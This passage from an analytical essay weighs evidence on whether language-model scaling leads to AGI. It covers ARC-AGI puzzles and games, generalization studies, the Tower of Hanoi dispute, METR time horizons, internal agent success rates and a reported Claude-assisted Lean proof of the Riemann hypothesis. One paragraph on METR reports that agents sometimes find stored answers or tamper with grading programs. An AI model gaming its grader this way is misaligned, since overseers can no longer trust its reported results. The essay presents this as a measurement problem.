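The term "base model" is ambiguous here too, because Qwen3's pretraining data includes text from earlier models. A reasoning strategy found in its base model may have come from another model's later training rather than from predicting human text.

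The largest commercial runs also differ in kind from the published experiments, because firms train models to use tools and carry out long programming tasks, with feedback along the way. Yue and colleagues suggest that this kind of interaction might overcome the limits they found. Epoch AI notes that scaling it up requires not only processors but also extensive testing and high-quality training tasks that people need time to design. It believes this is partly why OpenAI built GPT-5 by scaling up the later training of a model smaller than GPT-4.5.

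A firm could test this directly by taking problems that its best reasoning model solves, giving its base model thousands of attempts at each, and publishing both models' success rates by number of attempts. This might not settle the question for the long tasks that matter most to AGI, because a base model that fails a thousand times could still have every skill the task requires.

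## Tests on problems unlike the training data

Most of the experiments above tested models on mathematics and programming, which their developers had trained them on heavily. An AGI would also have to solve problems that nobody had prepared it for, and a high test score doesn't show by itself that a model can. Suppose a model correctly answers a question about how many kiwis a boy called Oliver picked over three days. It may be able to solve such problems in general, but it may also have memorized the answer during training, or the software running it may have passed the sum to a calculator.

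### Telling skill from memory

Researchers can largely rule out memorisation by writing new questions and keeping them private. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Hugh Zhang and colleagues wrote roughly 1,200 new problems to match GSM8K, a public set of maths problems that many firms used to report progress. Some models scored up to eight percentage points lower on the new problems, which suggests they had partly memorised the old ones. The leading models scored about the same on both.

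Altering existing questions takes less work than writing new ones. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple added irrelevant remarks to math problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The total is still 190, but some models subtracted the five small ones. Such remarks cut accuracy by up to about 65%, and by 17.5% for OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model.

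A more demanding test changes the rules of a familiar task. In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4 to add numbers in base 9, where 25 + 47 is 73. It was almost perfect at ordinary two-digit addition and much worse in base 9, although the method is the same. The drop shows that some of GPT-4's skill depended on how often it had seen base 10, but it doesn't prove that the model had only memorised sums, because people also slow down and make more mistakes in base 9.

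### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

François Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles use rules that are meant to be new to the solver, and some of the questions are kept private. A task from ARC-AGI-1, released in 2019, shows a few pairs of input and output grids in up to ten colours. The solver has to infer the rule that turns each input into its output, then apply it to a new grid. In one public task, green lines run across a black grid, and any black cells enclosed by green turn yellow. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a person needs about 30 seconds for a task like this. But people don't solve every task. In *H-ARC* (2024), Solim LeGris and colleagues gave the puzzles to more than 1,700 people, who solved 64% of the harder public set on average.

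Language models scored poorly for five years. In 2024 ARC Prize, the non-profit that Chollet co-founded to run the tests, recorded 5% for GPT-4o, 14% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 18% for o1-preview. *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025) recounts that in December 2024 an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75% at $200 a task and 88% at over $1,000 a task. Chollet reported at the time that OpenAI had trained o3 on 75% of the public training tasks, so the format was familiar, but each private task still had its own rule.

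The jump from GPT-4o to o3 counts against the strict version of the claim, because the two models' base networks predict text equally well. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the newest base models, without extra reasoning, still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026.

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, uses the same kind of grids as the earlier version but combines several rules in each task. In one public task, a small key matches colours to numbers of holes, and the solver must recolour each of the other shapes according to how many holes it has. People take about 300 seconds per task, ten times as long as on the earlier version. ARC Prize tested over 400 people, who averaged about 60%, and kept only tasks that at least two of them had solved. The leading models scored below 10% at launch. By December 2025 ARC Prize had verified a score of 37.6% for Anthropic's Opus 4.5, and in July 2026 GPT-5.6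 reached 92.5%.

Some of that rise may come from training on similar tasks. ARC-AGI files store colours as numbers, and Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think received only the numbers, yet its reasoning correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. *ARC-AGI-3* takes this as strong evidence that Gemini had trained on a good deal of ARC data. A firm can also use a model to generate millions of similar tasks, check the solutions automatically, and train on the reasoning that produced them. The foundation believes something like this has happened, on purpose or by accident. A model trained this way hasn't memorised the private answers, but it needs much less of the adaptability the test was meant to measure.

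### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with games in March 2026. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, can press a few keys or click on a cell, and gets no instructions and isn't told the goal. In the public game ls20, for example, the player moves a block around a map and discovers that some tiles change a pattern on the screen. The player has to make this pattern match the one on a door before the block's energy runs out. Pressing keys at random completes the first level about once in 355 tries.

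The score counts how many actions a player needs, including those spent finding out what the game is. If a capable first-time human player finishes a level in $h$ actions and the model takes $a$, the model scores roughly

$$S=\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2 .$$

A system that takes twice as many actions as the person scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking doesn't lower the score. Later levels carry more weight, and a score just above the person's on one level can make up for a slightly lower score on another.

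ARC Prize says humans can solve 100% of the games. It gave each game to ten members of the public and kept only the games that at least two of them finished, so the figure doesn't mean that a typical person can solve every game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public set. Alberto gives a much higher figure for people, 90% or more, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*.

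The best model at launch, Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Researchers at Duke University built a harness while studying a few of the games, and using it raised the model's score on one public game from 0% to 97.1%. On another game, which the researchers hadn't seen, the model scored 0% with or without the harness. The model could evidently read the screen and press the right keys, but people had supplied the strategy. ARC Prize therefore decided not to use a special harness for its official scores.

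However, OpenAI noticed that the plain set-up discarded a model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced a sixth as much output. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet accepted the point. He rules out harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark but allows general settings that any paying customer can use.

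### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for the model from September 2026. It scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model writes, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which keeps the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories. Both scores come from games that ARC Prize keeps semi-private. Firms don't get copies, but their models see the games over a network connection.

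Memory made more difference than reasoning effort. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points above its best result in the standard harness. The article also corrects a widespread comparison, which had appeared in The Next Web's own coverage, between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% there.

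The 62.7% figure is the right one for comparing firms' models under the same conditions, but 99.9% seems a fairer measure of what Astra can do, because the adapter tells the model nothing about the games and human players can use their memories too. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports the objection that rival developers can't use OpenAI's adapter. That is a problem when ranking models, but it doesn't undermine Astra's success.

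Later models have done about as well. The table combines figures from the Astra report with those in ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Model | Listed | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | September 2026 | 98.5% | 95.0% | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, provider adapter | September 2026 | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.9% |
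| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | September 2026 | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| Inkling 2 Small | November 2026 | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November 2026 | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| GPT-6.2 | November 2026 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

Astra's ARC-AGI-1 and 2 scores are the same in both rows because the two harnesses apply only to the games. *Results* gives one figure per model without naming the harness. Its figure for Astra matches the adapter run and its figure for Opus 5 matches the standard run, so part of the rise from July to November comes from better memory in the set-up.

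By the foundation's original standard, a system beats ARC-AGI-3 when it matches human action efficiency on private games it has never seen. Astra met this standard with the adapter. On 96% of levels, it needed fewer actions than the median person who finished the level, and on average it needed about half as many. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games, and it admits that it was wrong. Before the scores rose, Chollet said in Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* that rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI, so sceptics can't easily dismiss the result as irrelevant.

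ARC Prize calls Astra a step change but does not claim it is AGI. The games have fixed rules, a definite end and no chance events, and ARC Prize says they don't represent the complexity of the real world. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game, whereas ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they tried, plus small bonuses.

### Practice with the genre

Private games protect against memorised answers, but firms can still train models on games of the same type. ARC-AGI-3's format had been public for some time before Opus 5 and Astra came out. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares Opus 5's ARC-AGI-3 result with its score on Witness, a private set of puzzle games built by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 scored 43.4 on Witness, level with two models it had beaten easily or was expected to beat on ARC-AGI-3, and its lead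 over its predecessor was much smaller. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than its predecessor in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning says this fits training on similar games, though his test can't show what Anthropic trained on.

Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, nearly matches Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the older puzzles, ARC-AGI-1 and 2, but scores only 2.6% on the games in ARC-AGI-3, where Sonnet scores 72.4%. Some of that difference may come from the harness. Still, a model that scores 96.5% on a test of adapting to new rules but can hardly play a simple game had learned something narrower than adaptation. The same could be true of the models that now score near 100% on the games, and only a test in another unfamiliar format would show it. ARC Prize built its private games to differ from the public ones,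 so narrow practice is a less likely explanation for Astra's score on the games than for the ARC-AGI-2 scores.

### Do models learn the rules behind their data?

A model could also predict its training data well without learning what produces it. Controlled studies use small networks and artificial data so the researchers know the true rules. In the Othello experiment mentioned earlier, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on 20 million randomly generated games. The move it rated most likely was illegal 0.01% of the time. Othello has four possible opening moves, so they trained another network only on games that began with three of them and tested it on games that began with the fourth. Its top move was illegal 0.02% of the time, so it hadn't merely memorized sequences of moves.

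However, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (jylin04 et al., 2024) found that the network had learned many small local rules rather than one general procedure. Each rule covered a few squares in particular situations, and together the rules worked almost perfectly on ordinary games.

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a network on directions from New York taxi journeys. It nearly always proposed legal turns and found valid routes, but the street map implied by its choices contained roads that don't exist, some of which passed over other streets. When the researchers closed about 1% of the streets, the network's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 67%.

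Their 2025 study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, used planetary orbits. A network with 109 million parameters learned to predict the next positions of planets in simulated solar systems, with great accuracy. Isaac Newton got from orbits to a law of force,

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

which also applies to tides and cannonballs. To see whether the network had done anything similar, Vafa's team trained it a little further to output the force on each planet. Its forces were poor, and when software searched for a formula that fitted them, it found a strange one that changed from one sample of solar systems to the next. The team also gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro orbits along with some of the forces. They failed to recover the law too, although all three had read it many times in training.

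The network could predict planets' positions without learning about force, because planets follow ellipses and it only needed to fit those curves, as Johannes Kepler did decades before Newton. Ziming Liu and colleagues support this explanation in *From Kepler to Newton* (2026). When they changed how the network represented positions and limited its input to the most recent ones, so that it couldn't fit a whole curve, it formed internal quantities resembling Newton's forces. The failure therefore came from a particular way of training and isn't a limit on all such networks. It still weakens the hope behind the compression argument that accurate prediction will force a model to discover the underlying law.

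Current systems can also work out rules while solving a problem, without any change to their parameters. When ARC Prize let Astra run code in the games, Astra wrote a maze solver for a game with guards and patrols, added rules for combat and patrol movements, and wrote a script to compare its predictions with what happened. This is much closer to doing science than anything in the orbit network, but the games are small, and Astra could test a guess immediately by making a move.

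### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In June 2025 Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which many sceptics took as proof that reasoning models don't reason. They used four puzzles that they could make harder step by step. In one of them, the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With $N$ disks, the shortest solution takes $2^N-1$ moves.

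On easy puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better at medium difficulty, and on the hardest puzzles every model's accuracy fell to zero. The reasoning models also wrote less as the puzzles neared the difficulty at which they failed, though they had room to write more. Giving them the solution method in the prompt barely helped.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which Alex Lawsen wrote with Claude partly as a joke, raised two objections that people took seriously. First, the river-crossing puzzles with six or more pairs of travellers and a boat for three had no solution, yet the Apple team marked models wrong for not solving them. Second, the Tower of Hanoi test required every move to be written out, which for 15 disks means 32,767 moves. Model outputs sometimes included a statement that the pattern was clear and the list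 would stop there. The models could write a short program that prints the moves when asked for one.

The length limit doesn't explain all the failures, because models were already failing at eight to ten disks, where the solution takes 255 to 1,023 moves and fits well within the limit. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that models still had trouble at around eight disks, even when they could work in stages. But the models solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs when a solution existed. The failures in the original paper came partly from impossible puzzles and partly from a real weakness in carrying out long procedures without error.

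That weakness has shrunk. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Akshit Sinha and colleagues gave models a plan and all the facts they needed, so the models only had to keep a running total. GPT-5 completed more than 1,000 steps in one reply, while Claude Sonnet 4 completed 432. The researchers also found that a model is more likely to make a mistake when its earlier mistakes are in its context. Making the model bigger didn't fix this, but training it to reason mostly did. LeCun's formula for compounding errors leaves out both effects.

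A harness can remove most of the remaining errors. Elliot Meyerson and colleagues used a small model without reasoning training to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves (*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, 2025). Each call to the model made a single move, and the harness repeated the call until one answer led by several votes. If a call goes wrong once in 500 times and the errors are independent, a lead of three votes cuts the error rate to about $(1/500)^3$, or one in 125 million, and the chance of any mistake in a million moves to below 1%. But people had written the strategy and split up the task, so this is evidence about the system's reliability, not about its ability to work out what to do.

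### Learning from few examples

Models have solved several kinds of problem that sceptics said they couldn't, and the sceptics' best remaining argument is that models need far more text than people do to learn. A child has heard fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, and Qwen3's training text was roughly 270,000 times as long. Some of that text covers subjects no child knows, such as organic chemistry. In the BabyLM challenge, which Alex Warstadt and colleagues ran in 2023, teams trained models on 100 million words or fewer. The best entry beat models trained on trillions of words on the contest's language tests, so models can learn grammar from far less text than firms use, though the entry didn't acquire the larger models' knowledge.

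DeepMind's DQN program of 2015 needed the equivalent of about 38 days of play to learn an Atari game. In 2021, Weirui Ye and colleagues' EfficientZero did better than a human tester on the median game after two hours of play. Neither program is a language model, but the comparison shows that neural networks don't inherently learn slowly.

A trained language model can learn even faster from material in its prompt. Google gave Gemini 1.5 Pro a grammar book, a word list and about 400 example sentences in Kalamang, a language of Indonesian Papua with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web. The model translated from English into Kalamang nearly as well as a person who had studied the same material, but the gap was larger when translating from Kalamang into English. A human student would use both the example sentences and the grammar explanations in such a book, but Seth Aycock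 and colleagues later found that nearly all of the benefit to models came from the examples and very little from the explanations.

ARC-AGI-3 offers the most direct comparison between people and models, because both start each game without instructions and are scored on how many moves they need. By that measure, Astra learns faster than the typical tester. Chollet's definition of intelligence would also take into account everything Astra practised beforehand, which OpenAI hasn't disclosed. For an employer, the comparison based on moves alone may be more useful.

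### Learning after deployment

Human attempts at the games took a median of only 7.4 minutes, though, while people take months to learn most jobs. A current assistant can keep a record of its work in its context, the text it is reading, but its parameters stay the same. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), Dwarkesh Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away at the first mistake and writing instructions for the next. No instructions would be good enough for a new pupil to play well on the first try.

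Notes work better for some tasks than for others. Agno, a company that sells software for AI agents, had a stronger model save notes on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, then gave the notes to Gemini 3.7 Flash. Gemini's score rose from 37 to 96, and the model used a third as many tokens. Agno ran this test itself, and notes from an expert player are close to a walkthrough. But much office work also depends on knowing a company's procedures, which someone can write down. Patel's objection is stronger for skills that people can't put into words, such as judging when a client is about to leave.

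Long contexts have helped, but models have been less accurate with longer texts. In *NoLiMa* (2025), Ali Modarressi and colleagues hid a fact in a long text and asked about it in different words, so that a search for matching terms wouldn't find it. GPT-4o answered 99% of the questions correctly with short texts and 70% with texts of 32,000 tokens. Astra's near-perfect runs with condensed histories suggest that newer systems handle long records far better, at least when the record is about one game.

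Updating the parameters would be closer to how people learn. Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues tried this in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025). Their model read a passage, wrote its own study notes and trained on them. It then answered 47% of questions correctly without seeing the passage, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage alone. But as it learned more passages one after another, it got worse at answering questions about earlier ones. Researchers have known about this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, since the 1980s.

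The broad version of the claim therefore holds only if well-kept notes and long contexts can replace this kind of learning. The ARC-AGI-3 results suggest that they can for short, self-contained tasks, but don't show whether they can over months in the same job.

### Flawed questions and the meaning of a score

Test questions often contain errors. In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Aryo Pradipta Gema and colleagues checked 5,700 questions from MMLU, a widely used exam set. They estimated that 6.5% of all MMLU questions contained errors, and found errors in 57% of the virology questions they examined. A model that answered every question correctly would score about 94%, and one that scored much higher would probably have learned the mistakes. FutureHouse, a research non-profit, reported in 2025 that 29% of the chemistry and biology answers it reviewed in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very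 hard expert questions, conflicted with published research. Such errors make good models look worse and hide differences between them.

Even a test without errors may not measure the ability it is named for. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks. They found that many were meant to measure an ability such as reasoning but did not define it clearly, and that only 16% used statistical tests to compare models.

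ARC Prize scores only the output, so a model can also get credit for a right answer reached by the wrong rule. In *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (2025), Claas Beger and colleagues asked models for both the answer and the rule behind it. On simple ARC-style puzzles presented as text, o3 was as accurate as people or better. But its rules relied more often than people's on surface details, such as the numbers that stand for colours, and such rules would fail on other puzzles built around the same idea.

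ARC-AGI-3 reduces this problem because a wrong rule usually fails on a later level. The software also always shows which level the model has reached, so the model gets immediate feedback when it succeeds. Such feedback is rare at work. A scientist choosing a research question, or a manager deciding whether to close a shop, may wait years to find out whether they chose well, and may never be sure.

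## Observation of systems at work

Several groups now measure how AI systems perform on tasks closer to real jobs than puzzles and games are, but their results differ widely. By the best-known measure, the strongest models of early 2026 could complete software tasks that take a programmer two working days. Records from inside OpenAI and Google suggest the limit is tasks of a couple of hours at most, or minutes if the system has to be reliable. Yet in November 2026 a model did much of the work on a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

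### How METR computes a time horizon

METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a person. It pays programmers to attempt the task and times those who succeed. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that no single test was both easy enough for GPT-2 and hard enough for the models of 2025, so METR combined three. One has 66 single-step tasks that each take a programmer 30 seconds or less. The largest has 97 tasks, most of which take between a minute and five hours, and the third has seven research problems that each take at least eight hours. In January 2026 METR added more long tasks and removed some flawed ones. One of the harder tasks, described in the journalist Timothy B. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), is to rewrite parts of a program for graphics chips so that it tests trading strategies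 faster. This takes people about eight hours.

Models then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that relates the chance of success to the human time $t$:

$$P(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/H)^{\beta}}$$

$H$ is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve passes through 80%. Neither horizon measures how long the model works, which may be a few minutes.

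The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. METR evaluated Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026, and its 50% horizon is at least 16 hours. *The Real World vs the Graphs*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, reproduces a chart that puts its 80% horizon at about four hours. If 16 hours is the exact figure, the two horizons are enough to determine each model's curve of success rate against task length.

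| Human time for the task | Opus 4.5 succeeds | Mythos Preview succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 88% | 99% |
| 1 hour | 71% | 94% |
| 4 hours | 53% | 80% |
| 16 hours | 33% | 50% |
| 40 hours | 22% | 29% |

The 50% horizon has grown from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. It doubled twice in those last six months, compared with a long-run trend of one doubling every six or seven months. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra guessed that the horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by early March she thought that much too low (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026).

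The recent values are very uncertain. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the tasks cannot show the limit of a model that solves some of the hardest ones. Cotra, who works at METR, adds that the set has few very long tasks and that the times humans would need for many of them are guesses. Joel Becker, also of METR, told Lee that adding or removing one task could have moved an early estimate for Opus 4.6 from 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks. Longer tasks would be expensive, since one human attempt at a 160-hour task costs $8,000 at METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour. In METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

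Cheating makes the strongest models even harder to compare, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. An agent (a model that works through a task on its own with tools) may find the stored answer or tamper with the program that grades its work. METR usually counts such passes as failures, which avoids crediting a model with work it didn't do but may understate what it could have done honestly. If a fifth of Opus 4.5's passes at every task length had been cheats, its honest success rate would be 50% on tasks it had appeared to pass 62.5% of the time, and its horizon would drop from nearly five hours to about two.

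### Objections to the METR graph

Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the benchmark is almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. He first objects that the tasks are unlike real work. METR had said much the same, and listed the differences: a program can score every task, no other agents are involved, resources are rarely scarce, one mistake seldom ruins everything, and the environment changes only when the model changes it. METR also rated its tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness". On the messier half, no model in the original study succeeded more than 30% of the time, and Witkin argues that METR should have made this its main result.

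He is right that the messier tasks are a better guide to employment. But the study covered models only up to early 2025, and METR found that although models scored lower on messy tasks, those scores had risen about as fast as scores on tidy ones.

Witkin is much more concerned about the human times. METR recruited programmers mainly through its staff's professional contacts and got about three successful attempts per task. It paid them by the hour, which rewards slowness, though it also gave bonuses for finishing quickly. If all these times are twice as long as they should be, every horizon is too long by one doubling, but the growth rate stays the same. The error would matter more if it were larger for long tasks, because the newest models' horizons depend on those. He adds that about a third of the task families he could check have public solutions, which models may have seen in training.

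Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, concentrates on reliability. Succeeding half the time is a low standard, and METR publishes no time horizons for 95% or 99% success. If the curve for Mythos Preview holds that far, its 99% horizon is about ten minutes. The current tasks can't measure this well, since a few faulty ones would keep even a perfect model below 99%. Marcus also points out that the graph covers only software, and that much of the recent gain probably came from tools such as code interpreters rather than bigger models. The point about tools counts against the strict version of the scaling claim but not the broad version, which already includes them. The graph's restriction to software is a problem for both versions.

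### Success rates inside OpenAI and Google

AI firms can see how often their own staff succeed in handing work to an agent. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November update of figures first published in September, gives these success rates for research tasks:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Naam uses these data, and a similar chart that Google DeepMind published with its Gemini 4 Argon model, to argue that the well-known graphs badly overstate what AI can do. At an 80% success rate, he finds a horizon of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He then estimates the 80% horizon on METR's measure from the models' scores on Epoch's capability index, where a five-point rise has accompanied a doubling of that horizon. These estimates are 41 times his figure for Google and 33 times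 his figure for OpenAI. *AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 scenario of very fast progress, overshoots by more than a hundredfold.

He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts imply. This conclusion depends on the choice of 80%. If we fit METR's curve to the four percentages above, placing each band at its midpoint on a logarithmic scale, the 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes in March to a little over two hours in October, doubling every five months. This is slightly faster than METR's long-run trend. The same fit puts the 80% horizon at 13 minutes in March and 16 in October. The calculation is crude because each curve has only two points and the 80% value lies well outside the bands, though it matches Naam's figure for October. Agents seem to have become much more likely to complete long tasks but hardly more dependable on short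 ones.

One reason could be failures unrelated to task length. In a real office, a request may be ambiguous, a password may be missing, or a tool may break. Suppose 15% of tasks fail this way, however short they are. On the curve for Mythos Preview, the 50% horizon would fall from 16 hours to 11, but the 80% horizon would fall from four hours to one. If 20% of tasks failed this way, there would be no 80% horizon. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for unclear or impossible requests and faulty tools, and says the size of this adjustment has little effect on his overall conclusions.

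The two measures also use different people as the baseline. METR times a generally skilled programmer who is new to the code. Naam cites an estimate that a specialist who works with that code every day may be up to ten times faster, and a firm's researchers are specialists in their own code. If the full factor of ten applies, everything else, including the messiness Witkin complains of, accounts for only about a factor of three in a 33-fold gap.

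METR measures how difficult a task a system can complete when someone has fully specified the task and written a program to mark it, while OpenAI measures how often handing over a task works at one company. OpenAI's measure is closer to what AGI requires, but OpenAI estimates the human times instead of measuring them, and it doesn't report how often a human colleague would have completed the same request without asking follow-up questions. Agents can also be useful even if their success rate is low. When asked what they would trade to keep the agents for three months, OpenAI's researchers gave a median answer of 30% of their team's computing power.

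Systems would need five doublings to close a 33-fold gap. That would take about two years at the pace of OpenAI's 50% figures and roughly eight to ten years at the pace of its 80% figures. Seven months of data from one firm are not enough to determine which pace will last.

### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann studied the function

$$\zeta(s)=1+\frac{1}{2^s}+\frac{1}{3^s}+\frac{1}{4^s}+\cdots$$

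and its extension to complex numbers, for which the sum itself need not settle on a value. He proposed that, apart from an infinite family of "trivial" ones, every point where the function equals zero has a real part of exactly 1/2. The positions of these zeros determine how far the number of primes below a given size can stray from the standard estimate. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved it.

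Anthropic describes an earlier request for Claude to work on the Riemann hypothesis, which led instead to a new result about the zeta function that Alpöge and a colleague examined. The successful attempt took about six weeks. Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) dates its start to 6 October. Alpöge tried several approaches, made the breakthrough on 15 November by combining existing methods, and reached a more general version of the hypothesis a day later.

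By his account, he steered the research towards promising approaches while Claude proposed and developed arguments, increasingly on its own. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) mentions one contribution he credits to Claude, choosing the length of a chain of "theta lifts", which carry information from one family of functions to another. He says that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end, and that he has not mastered some of the mathematics the proof uses.

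Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every logical step. A proof can pass this check without proving what its author claims if the code states an easier problem, assumes something unproved, or exploits a bug in the checker. The Lean community and the maintainers of Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, looked for all three. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), they confirmed that the statement is identical to the one already in Mathlib. Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled all 175,187 files and found that the main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms.

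To guard against bugs, people ran the proof through several independently written checkers. Two of these have been formally proven never to accept an incorrect proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The communities certified the result on 21 November. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors.

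The theorem is almost certainly true, but mathematicians will take longer to recognize it. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved after the certification. According to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, the institute's rules require publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance. The general version that Alpöge proved covers only the Dirichlet L-functions, one family of the functions for which mathematicians expect a similar result.

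Nobody yet understands the whole argument. A rewrite has cut it to about 76,000 lines. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) credits the rewrite to Luke Sernau and collaborators, while Mowshowitz's *AI #196* (2026) credits it to Anthropic using Claude. The division of labour is also unconfirmed, since the account of it comes from an announcement by an Anthropic employee in the week of the company's stock-market debut. The announcement didn't name the version of Claude or give the computing cost.

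Claude can't have copied its proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because no one had written one. The proof did combine known methods, as most human proofs do. Sceptics often say that language models can only recombine what people have already written, but if recombination can settle a question that mathematicians couldn't answer for 167 years, that description doesn't tell us much about what models can't do. A narrower objection still stands, which is that perhaps models can connect existing ideas but not create one like Riemann's insight that the zeros of the zeta function govern the primes. Mathematicians will be better able to judge this once they know what the new proof contains.

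The result is weaker evidence of generality. A person chose the problem and steered the work, and Lean could catch every false step, so errors only caused delays. A system that succeeds only half the time can try again, because a checker will identify the successful attempt. The collaboration produced over 250,000 pages, far more than anyone could check by hand. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks also suits mathematics better than almost any other subject. The proof therefore supports the broad version of the claim in one field, but provides little evidence about pretraining and dialogue training alone.

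Other results from the same month show how much the checker matters. On 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI released separate Lean proofs that two classes of algebraic problem, VP and VNP, differ in difficulty. According to Anthropic's paper, only AI readers had judged whether its formal statements match the informal claims. Mathlib's existing definition had made that step easy for Riemann. In physics, Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a Stanford physicist who also works for OpenAI, used GPT-6 Astra to write an 83-page proposal for a quantum theory of gravity. Physicists have no equivalent of Lean for checking whether a theory describes nature correctly, and VentureBeat describes the proposal as unverified and contested.

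### Research and paid work without an automatic check

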